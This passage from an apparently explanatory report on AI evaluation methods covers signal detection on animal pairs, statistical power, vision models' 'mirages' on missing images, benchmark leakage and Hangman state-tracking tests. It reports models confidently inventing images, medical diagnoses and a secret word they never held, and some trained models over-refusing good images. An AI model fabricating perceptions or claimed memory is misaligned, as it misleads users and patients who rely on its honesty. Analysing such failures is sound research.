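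Rayeed and colleagues also built a set of hard pairs. They used DINOv2, an image-recognition model, to measure how alike two photographs look, then chose pairs in which different animals look alike or the same animal looks different. Seventeen models had a negative d′ on this set, from −0.09 to −0.93, which means they answered "same" more often when the animals were different than when they were the same. The remaining model answered "same" for every pair, so its d′ was zero throughout.

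Guessing would give a d′ near zero, so these models weren't guessing. Rayeed and colleagues think the models answer according to how alike the animals look, which is the wrong clue for the hard pairs. MegaDescriptor, a specialist program that checks whether the similarity of two pictures exceeds a threshold, also fell to −0.97 on the zebras. For several models, the sign of d′ flipped while its size barely changed. InternVL3-8B, for example, went from 0.68 on random pairs to −0.74 on hard ones.

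This makes the positive scores on random pairs less impressive. For leopards, DINOv2 rated a random matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair 84% of the time, so a model could do fairly well without checking the spots. For belugas, that figure was 39%, which is below chance, yet the models still averaged a d′ of 0.38, so they must have used some information that DINOv2's ratings don't capture. A positive d′ shows that a model can distinguish matching from non-matching pairs to some extent, but finding out which clue it uses requires a control like the hard pairs.

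The models also said yes more often on the hard pairs, and Rayeed and colleagues object that a model aware of its own uncertainty should become more cautious. But c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so it would also become more negative if the hard pairs looked more alike overall and the threshold stayed the same.

### How many trials a test needs

A model that is guessing rarely scores exactly 50%. On 100 trials it will score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so a tester needs enough trials to tell a modest ability from luck. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an ability of a given size when the model has it, and 80% is a common target.

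Suppose the tester wants to tell 60% accuracy from 50%, with 80% power and a 5% risk of passing a model that only guesses. The number of trials is approximately:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))²

The 1.645 is z(0.95) and sets the 5% risk, while the 0.842 is z(0.80) and sets the power. The square roots measure how much single answers vary at each accuracy. The result is about 153 trials for a one-sided test, which looks only for scores above chance. A two-sided test also looks for scores below chance, like those on the hard animal pairs. It uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and needs about 194 trials.

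Smaller abilities take many more trials. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 617 one-sided, while telling 65% from 50% takes only 67.

Comparing two models is usually even harder. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) finds that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 969 questions. Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one helps, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does these calculations.

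The usual formulas for the margin of error can be badly wrong for small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the standard formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. An exact calculation puts the lower end of the 95% interval at about 83%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars tend to be too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend alternatives that are just as easy to use.

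### What a chance score can establish

A model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right on a two-alternative test has the score expected from guessing. But a model with a true accuracy of 55% would score 50 or lower about 18% of the time. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 40% to 60%.

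The tester can instead report an upper bound, stating with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy on items like these is below about 58%. For a two-alternative test without bias, that means a d′ below about 0.29. If the model gets 500 right out of 1,000, the bound falls to 52.6%. It helps to decide beforehand how much ability would be negligible. If the limit is 55% accuracy and the model really is guessing, the tester needs about 619 trials for an 80% chance of getting the upper bound below 55%.

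In a yes-or-no test, the tester should calculate an upper bound on d′ as well as on accuracy, because a bias towards one answer can keep accuracy near chance even when d′ is well above zero. A model with 99 hits and 95 false alarms in 100 trials of each kind has an accuracy of only 52% but a d′ of 0.68. The bound on d′ will be loose when the model gives almost every item the same answer.

In research on unconscious learning, psychologists often treated a chance score on an awareness test as evidence that people were unaware of what they had learned. In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) reviewed 73 studies of one kind of unconscious learning. *Regressive research* reports that they pooled 67 experiments, none of which had found significant awareness by itself. Together, the experiments showed a small but clear effect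 of 0.16 standard deviations. The average power of the awareness tests was about 0.2, so they would have missed a real effect of typical size about four times out of five.

Averages can also hide a minority of participants who perceive something. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* proposes tests of whether every participant is unaware, and in simulations these detected a few slightly aware participants more often than the usual tests did. Similarly, an AI model that can see large objects but not small ones can score close to chance overall if most of the objects are small.

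A *Bayes factor* compares how well guessing and a particular alternative each predict a result, so it can show how strongly a chance score favours guessing. A score of 50 out of 100 is 7.7 times as likely if the model is guessing as if its true accuracy is 60%. Compared with a true accuracy of 55%, the factor is only 1.7, so the score is almost no evidence against an ability that small. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* takes this approach with people. Participants scored 50.17% on a test of awareness of hidden faces, with an interval from 47.65% to 52.70%. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor against the score they would expect from aware participants, about five points above chance, rather than treating the result as proof of unawareness.

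### Repeats, related items and several tries

Because models choose their words with some randomness, testers often ask each question several times. This reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't add questions. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester should average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

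Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, makes repeated answers agree more often. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. At zero temperature, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within questions but increases the differences between them.

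Related questions cause the same trouble as repeats. *GYROval* (2026) measures its size with a standard formula, the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of answers in a group and ρ is how strongly they correlate. Suppose a tester asks about each of 20 drawings ten times, and answers about the same drawing have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 200 answers count as only about 36 independent ones. In data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that allowing for groups made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages.

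Minimal pairs can have the opposite effect, making the usual standard error too large. For example, a model that always answers "top" gets exactly one drawing in every pair right, so its score is always 50%. Treating each pair, with all its rewordings and repeats, as one group accounts for both effects.

Some scores count a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds. This makes sense for code, if a program can check which attempt works. In a forced choice, this scoring mostly rewards guessing. With five independent guesses per question, a model would be right at least once on 97% of two-option questions and 76% of four-option ones, so the tester would have to compare its score with those figures instead of 50% and 25%.

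The same thing can happen with whole tests. If a tester tries 20 wordings on a model that only guesses, and the model has a 5% chance of passing with each, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once if the results are independent. *Holm's procedure*, which the evalci library applies, requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It works only if the tester includes every wording they tried, not just the ones they report.

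## Checking whether a model sees an image

GPT-5's report on a chest X-ray that nobody had attached came from a test called Phantom-0. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent the models only the text. The questions covered 20 categories, such as brain scans, number plates, handwriting and birds, with ten questions in each. The researchers use *mirage* to mean a confident description of a picture that nobody supplied.

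Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also scored the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate depends heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%, even though people use this instruction to make models look more carefully.

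In medicine, the invented findings skewed towards serious illness. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about a heart trace, mole photograph, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide, 200 times each, without providing any of the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. The request may have contributed to this, because it stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis".

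### Benchmark scores without the pictures

A model that invents missing pictures might still use real ones. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos. They divided the score without pictures by the score with pictures and called the result the *mirage score*. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the pictures. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones highest.

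As in the hearing tests of Foo and colleagues, this ratio includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% with pictures and 50% without on four-option questions, its mirage score is 50/80, or 62.5%, but the share of its above-chance score that it keeps is smaller:

(50 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 45%

If the questions were yes-or-no, the same two scores would give zero, because guessing alone would account for the whole 50%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

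Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three models answered correctly without pictures on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to apply the correction. MicroVQA covers microscope images and MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medicine, both with five options per question. MMMU-Pro covers college subjects and has four options per question.

| Benchmark | Model | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
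|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
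| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got roughly half of their above-chance score without pictures, which is a serious flaw in the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest of the three with pictures, kept only 25% to 35% of its above-chance score without them.

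Gemini 3 Pro's results also don't fit one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. But on MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without pictures and gained 37 points with them. Its results on MedXpertQA-MM also contradict the claim, by a smaller margin. The claim and these figures may come from different runs.

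Even the corrected ratio reflects the questions more than the models. For most of these benchmarks, the prompt required the model to select an answer, so it couldn't properly decline, and a right answer mainly shows that the question's text gives away the answer.

Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on three sets of questions about everyday photographs. Without the pictures, all seven fell to near chance. When the researchers added "unknown" as an option, six models still never chose it without a picture, and the seventh chose it only 11% of the time.

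For the mirage study's most quoted result, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA. ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and the model was given the questions without the X-rays. On test questions that weren't in its training data, it beat every leading picture-reading model they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

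The comparison is uneven because the small model had practised on 100,000 questions with the same hidden patterns, and the radiologists presumably hadn't. The result proves that it's possible to do very well on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray, but not that the leading models did so. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus argues that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, probably won't be vulnerable until entirely new techniques exist. A text model's success on a test with hidden patterns is weak support for that forecast.

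### Telling the model that the picture is missing

Asadi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 questions with the images removed, either without comment or with a warning that the image was gone and the model should take its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with the warning on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two. If the warning made no difference, a split that uneven would happen about once in a thousand tries, assuming the subjects are independent.

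They suggest that when nobody mentions the missing picture, the model behaves as if it had one and uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. There are also more ordinary explanations. The warning contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image, and a request to guess may simply lead to less careful work. The comparison covers only one model, and the researchers didn't examine its internal workings.

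To find questions that a model can answer without the picture, people who build benchmarks often leave the picture out and ask the model to guess. Whichever explanation is right, the result means this check would miss some of those questions. A no-input control should therefore include a run that leaves out the picture without comment.

Naming the benchmark in the prompt can also help a model answer without seeing the image. When given no images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM if the prompt named the dataset. This suggests that it had learned patterns in those datasets, or some of their questions, during training.

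### Removing the questions that leak

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. The tester runs every model without pictures, deletes each question that any of them got right, and then scores the models with pictures on the remaining questions. With the three models in the table, B-Clean kept 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's score with pictures fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the cleaned set. Guessing would give 20%, so it looks as if GPT-5.1 could barely use the pictures.

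That reading is wrong, because B-Clean also removes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a benchmark that had no leaks, or 58% if the questions had four options.

The cleaning also changes what a low score means. GPT-5.1 got all 240 remaining questions wrong without pictures, so it would have scored zero if it had ignored the pictures and repeated those answers. The baseline is therefore between zero and 20%, depending on how often the model repeats its earlier answers, and a score of 15.4% isn't evidence that pictures made it do worse than guessing.

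Most of the evidence that GPT-5.1 used the pictures is in the questions that B-Clean deleted. Without pictures, GPT-5.1 got 456 of the 1,042 questions right, all of them among the 802 that B-Clean deleted. With pictures, it got about 641 right, about 604 of them among the deleted questions and 37 among the 240 that B-Clean kept. It therefore got at least 148 (43%) of the 346 deleted questions that it had missed without pictures right with them, compared with 15% of the kept questions.

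Some of the 148 may be due to luck, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Another model had got each of them right from the text, so GPT-5.1 might have done the same for some of them on a second attempt. Even so, the fall from 61.5% to 15.4% clearly exaggerates how much of the original score came from leaks.

The same reasoning makes high scores, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 73% on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, more impressive. A model that repeated its earlier answers on that version would have scored zero, rather than the 25% expected from guessing.

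Asadi and colleagues point out that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. The models that swapped places ended up 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. Those gaps are about five and ten questions, too few to say which model is better.

The B-Clean paper notes that the scores can only be used to compare models that took part in the cleaning, that adding another model would lead to more questions being deleted, and that some leaky questions may survive. It explicitly does not claim that models never use images or that every high benchmark score is invalid. Testers who can choose the pictures can pair them as *NaturalBench* does instead of deleting questions.

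### Looking inside the models

A mirage may occur because nothing inside the model registers that the picture is missing. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested this in nine open-weight models by asking 1,000 questions about photographs, then asking them again with a black rectangle in place of each photograph. They also trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity to find out what information it contained.

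The probes distinguished black rectangles from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. Yet the models invented answers about the black rectangles at rates ranging from 1.1% to 99.4%. A failure to register the rectangles therefore can't explain the invented answers.

This finding is narrow. A black rectangle looks very different from a photograph, and Hong and Quan note that their probes don't show whether a model uses the information to produce its answer. Their test also differs from that of Asadi and colleagues, who supplied no picture at all.

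Hong and Quan had to withdraw a much more dramatic result. Earlier versions of their paper reported that in 75.9% of cases models detected the blank picture, were affected by it and still invented an answer, and that they never refused. To identify refusals, Hong and Quan compared the probability a model assigned to its own response with the probability it assigned to a stock sentence such as "The image is completely black." A model almost always assigns a higher probability to its own response than to a sentence someone else wrote, even when that response is a refusal, so the test counted 4,299 refusals as invented answers. In the corrected version, the 75.9% figure falls to 28.1%, and models properly refused in 47.8% of cases.

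In the corrected results, the two Qwen3-VL models, the newest Qwen generation tested, refused to answer 93% and 98% of the questions. Size alone didn't help consistently. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 invented answers 76% of the time, compared with 46% for the 11-billion version. Hong and Quan suspect that Qwen3-VL improved because of the later stages of training, but they can't separate that effect from other changes between generations.

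It is harder to tell whether a model ignores a picture it has been given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to try to detect this from the internal activity of two open-weight models. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the picture, and as genuine if the model said it couldn't answer without the picture. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired slightly different wordings of the same question whose answers had received opposite labels.

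After training on these pairs, linear probes identified the labels of a separate set of answers with 57% to 81% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The higher figures are somewhat inflated, because for part of the model the researchers report the best result from the many places they tested. A second kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture, reached 71% to 97%. But in the run without the picture, the model had already answered or refused, and the label depends on which it did, so the high accuracy is much less surprising than it looks.

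Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the wording of the question or forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. If they are right, rewriting questions that hint at their answers would remove only the first kind. Their main evidence is that the probes worked better on VQA-RAD, whose short questions reveal little, than on the other benchmarks. They call this a hypothesis and accept that their labels are rough. A model that gives the same answer both times may have guessed correctly and then confirmed the guess by looking.

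### Training models to decline

Ordinary training doesn't show a model questions paired with the wrong picture, so the model never learns how to handle them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that this causes mirages, and one of its experiments supports the idea. Further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with the correct pictures raised its share of invented answers about blank and wrong pictures from 45% to 96%.

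The remedy is to train the model on each question with four pictures: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (another chest X-ray, for instance) and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer only when the picture is correct. Over 15 training runs on ten models, invented answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the researchers hadn't used in training.

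The models mostly learned to handle the cases they were trained on. When the researchers added only blank pictures to the training, the model stopped inventing answers about them but still did so for 92% of the wrong pictures. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct pictures hardly helped either, and it still invented answers 77% of the time overall.

The training also makes the models refuse more good pictures. Before it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.6% of them. Afterward, the figure ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs that differed only in their random starting point. Another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of good pictures after one run, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

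Signal detection theory helps to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, we can count a hit when the model avoids inventing an answer about an unsuitable picture, and a false alarm when it refuses a good one. The false-alarm rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, which gives these values of d′:

| Unsuitable picture | Invented answers before | Invented answers after | d′ before | d′ after |
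|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The model became much better at telling blank pictures from good ones. It also invented answers less often when given a wrong picture of the same kind, but the drop was only about as large as we would expect from a model that refuses more often whatever the picture. The apparent fall in d′ may not be real, because the figures average four runs with different thresholds, and the scoring also gave credit for describing what the wrong picture showed, which isn't a refusal. But there is no sign that the training made the model better at noticing that it had the wrong patient's X-ray.

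Much of this drawback comes from the refusal threshold, which developers can adjust after training. In one run, making the model less likely to start its answer with a refusal cut false refusals from 29% to 10% but raised invented answers from 6% to 10%.

A separate program can also check whether the model sees the image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) use one that measures how well the picture matches the question, then releases or withholds the model's answer. Fourteen models gave mirages in 57% to 75% of a set of test cases without the program, which reduced the rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared its training with several such detectors on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best detectors stopped invented answers about as well as the training did, but they left fewer right answers about good pictures, because a detector can only withhold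 answers. Simply telling the model to abstain when in doubt cut invented answers to 7%, but the model then refused to answer for 38% of the good pictures.

Retraining does not always work. Hong and Quan trained the same model to prefer the answers it had given with a photograph over those it had given with a black rectangle. The rate of invented answers about black rectangles rose from 46% to 99.7%. They think the model memorized the preferred wording without learning to use the image.

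### When the picture is there

A model can describe an image wrongly even when it receives the right one. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of unusual cases from real patients, includes a scan taken after an operation. The models invented a fracture and an operation to fix it, and missed the surgical hardware in the patient.

Lan and colleagues looked for a similar problem in ordinary photographs. They asked whether a particular object was present, then blacked out the object and asked again. Qwen3-VL-32B said yes 96% of the time before the change and 90% of the time after it. When the researchers blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, it said yes 74% of the time. The shape of a blacked-out patch can reveal an object such as a baseball glove, so they also replaced objects with unrelated ones. Six models still reported the original object between 27% and 63% of the time. The models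 evidently used the pictures, because they performed near chance without them, but they often relied on the rest of the scene instead of the object.

Simple drawings have no surrounding scene to help a model guess. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, seven tasks with lines, circles and squares, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross, or naming the letter in a word that has a red ring around it. Four leading models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for random guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but didn't measure it.

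"Blind" is too strong a word for these results, because GPT-4o could tell the drawings apart to some extent. When two circles overlapped by 5% of their diameter, it was right 97% of the time. When there was a gap of the same size, it was right only 18% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.0, with a heavy bias towards reporting contact that made GPT-4o do much worse than guessing when there was a small gap.

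The models in BlindTest are now two years old. *Vision Language Models are Biased* cites OpenAI's report that its o3 and o4-mini models reached 90% on the benchmark in 2025, using tools to crop and enlarge the pictures. More recently, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was almost always right about the 10% differences in Watanabe's control drawings.

Familiar things can be harder for a model than abstract shapes, because it may know what the answer usually is. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tests this with altered pictures, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes or a chessboard with a piece missing. Five leading models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. They averaged 17% correct on the altered ones, where about 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. They did worst on animals, counting the legs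 correctly only 2% of the time when there was an extra one.

The average of 17% includes optical illusions with yes-or-no answers, where the models got 51% and guessing would give 50%. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11%. The perfect score on the unaltered control pictures shows that the models recognized the animal, but not that they could count its legs, because a model can know that a puma has four legs without counting them.

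Another experiment suggests that expectation caused only some of the models' errors. When the researchers removed the background or changed the surroundings so that the subject was less recognizable, their average score rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. The models still got most questions wrong. The pictures weren't trivial for people either, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

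*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these tests and includes models from late 2026. Its 2,876 questions need little besides looking, such as counting objects, following a line through a tangle, reading distorted text and spotting a mirrored pattern. The researchers kept a question only if three people answered it correctly, and they removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. The model answers in a few words, without a list of options.

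OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was close behind at 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra's results vary enormously from one ability to another, and so does its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that saw the same pictures at the same size:

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Finding the odd cell in a grid and similar tasks | 54.3% | 92.6% |
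| Recognizing shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Following lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognizing mirrored patterns | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Reading text exactly | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

These are large gains, but some of the groups are small. The percentages for following lines correspond to 7 and 21 correct answers out of 25, and those for counting correspond to 14 and 36 out of 131.

After checking that people could solve the questions, Su and colleagues removed the ones that models already answered reliably. GPT-6 Astra's score of 27.5% on counting therefore means that it solved about a quarter of the harder counting questions that remained, not that it miscounts nearly three-quarters of the things people show it. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models used to pick out the easy questions, the selection would also have lowered its score and made the later model's improvement look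 bigger.

Su and colleagues count a question as solved if any of three attempts is right, which raises the scores and rewards guessing. One question asks which of five directions a cartoon fox is looking in, and three random guesses would include the right answer 49% of the time. People score 100% because the test includes only questions that all three annotators answered correctly. The annotators could also enlarge the pictures.

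Su and colleagues also looked at questions that every leading model had failed. One picture contains 106 rings of a particular colour, and GPT-6 Astra counted 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts. Another contains a speech bubble with the misspelled word "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. As with the four-striped Adidas shoe, the models reported what such a picture would normally contain. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different ways of failing, so the examples don't show how common each one is. A model could also see a picture correctly and still answer wrongly because it misunderstood the question or reasoned badly.

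## Checking whether a model keeps track of a state

The host in Hangman thinks of a word, remembers it and tells the player which letters it contains. Chatbots readily offer to host, and they tend to open with a claim such as "I'm thinking of a secret word." *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with Google's Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning. According to the summary, Gemini chose GALAXY and drew six blanks. When the user asked whether the word had an A, Gemini said no, and the summary for that turn gave the word as JUNGLE.

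A user who didn't open the summary would have noticed nothing wrong, because many six-letter words have no A. Baldelli and colleagues played the same opening with ChatGPT and Claude, then asked all three assistants whether the word was written down anywhere they could see. All three said it wasn't. But in asking, the researchers had urged them to admit that they didn't have a word, so the admission is also a self-description and not much better evidence than the original claim.

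### Copying the conversation

To test the claim, Baldelli and colleagues copy the conversation after four turns. In one copy, the player asks the model to reveal its word. In each of the other copies, the player asks whether the word is a particular candidate, and the model must answer yes or no. The five candidates are the revealed word and four others that fit all the clues so far. A model that has a word should say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

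This result is called *self-consistency*. In *over-confirmation*, the model answers yes to the revealed word and to at least one other candidate. In *state substitution*, it answers no to the revealed word and yes to a different one. In *all denial*, it answers no to every candidate. In *leakage*, the secret appears in the conversation before the player asks for it, which invalidates the game whatever the model answers afterwards.

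A model with no word can pass by luck. If it says yes to each candidate with probability 1/5, it will pass 1/5 × (4/5)⁴ of the time, or 8.2%, which is the highest pass rate for any fixed probability. With probability 1/2, it will pass only 3.1% of the time.

Baldelli and colleagues ran the test on four open-weight models, with 50 games for each combination of model and memory design. They also used a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. In the "conversation only" games, the software deleted the model's hidden reasoning after each turn. The retrieval systems are four existing products or research tools that save notes about a conversation and look up the relevant ones later. The private notes are a short text that only the model can see, and the model rewrites it as the game goes on.

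| Game and memory design | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, retrieval systems | 0–6% | 6–14% | 2–6% | 2–8% |
| Hangman, all reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Hangman, private notes, updated every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
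| Diagnosis, conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, retrieval systems | 0–4% | 2–50% | 8–20% | 6–28% |
| Diagnosis, all reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Diagnosis, private notes, updated when the model chooses | 46% | 50% | 14% | 26% |
| Diagnosis, private notes, updated every turn | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

In Hangman, the models that had only the conversation did about as well as guessing. Even a score of 12% is six games out of 50, and a guesser would pass at least that many about 22% of the time. The retrieval systems didn't help, because they save what people said in the conversation and nobody had said the secret word. One of them had saved that the user wanted to guess the letter H. Keeping all the reasoning worked well but took about ten times as much text as the private notes, which were usually under 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

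The diagnosis game is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of the time with only the conversation and 50% with one of the retrieval systems, far more often than it would by guessing. This is probably because it inferred the same illness from the same symptoms in every copy. When asked to reveal its secret, it strongly tended to name sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A model that keeps producing the same answer can pass without having stored anything, so a good score should be compared with the conversation-only score before it counts as evidence of memory.

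Qwen3 32B failed the diagnosis game under every design, mostly because it revealed the illness, which a better memory wouldn't prevent. Other failures look like a bias toward answering yes or no. GPT-OSS 20B tended to answer no to every candidate, and GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words in Hangman.

### Why the conversation isn't enough

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model which sees only the public conversation can't do this job properly. Suppose the board shows a three-letter word with A in the middle, both "cat" and "can" fit everything said so far, and the player guesses T. The right answer is yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "can". But the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is identical in the two cases, so it must say yes with the same probability in both. Answering correctly every time would require a probability of 100% for "cat" and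 0% for "can". The model can't get around this by writing the secret into the conversation, because the player would see it.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why a model can't hold a freely chosen word in its internal activity without writing it down. Servers keep some of that activity to save work, but the text and the model's fixed weights completely determine it. Randomness enters only when the model picks the next token to write, so if it never wrote the word, it never picked "cat" over "can".

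However, the proof allows for a model that uses "planet" in every game. Such a model could answer every question correctly from the public conversation alone, because its weights would supply the word. The proof shows only that the replies must be wrong for at least one possible secret. A model like this is somewhat plausible, since GPT-OSS 120B had a marked tendency to reveal "planet" in the Hangman games. The theorem does rule out a host that might have chosen either word and then stuck to its choice.

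The theorem doesn't apply to a model with private memory, because its replies no longer depend only on the conversation. The model can answer a question about T differently if its private note contains "cat" than if it contains "can". Hidden reasoning kept between turns would serve the same purpose, so the theorem applies to reasoning models only if the software deletes that reasoning after each turn.

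Deleting a model's earlier reasoning was common in 2025 but is less common now. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's programming interface keeps this reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later models, and removes it for older ones, including Sonnet 4.5, which hosted one of the Hangman games. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that refers to GPT-5.5, still describes reasoning as discarded after each step of a conversation. But OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting that makes the reasoning from all earlier turns available. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists this setting only for GPT-5.6 and newer. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* explains that developers using Gemini can preserve the reasoning by sending back an encrypted record of it.

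These documents are for programmers, and a consumer app may work differently. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that OpenAI doesn't document whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps any reasoning. Even when the reasoning is kept, it helps only if the model wrote the word in it. The 2025 games are therefore weak evidence of what a current assistant would do, and finding out requires rerunning the test on the product itself.

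### Consistent answers without a secret

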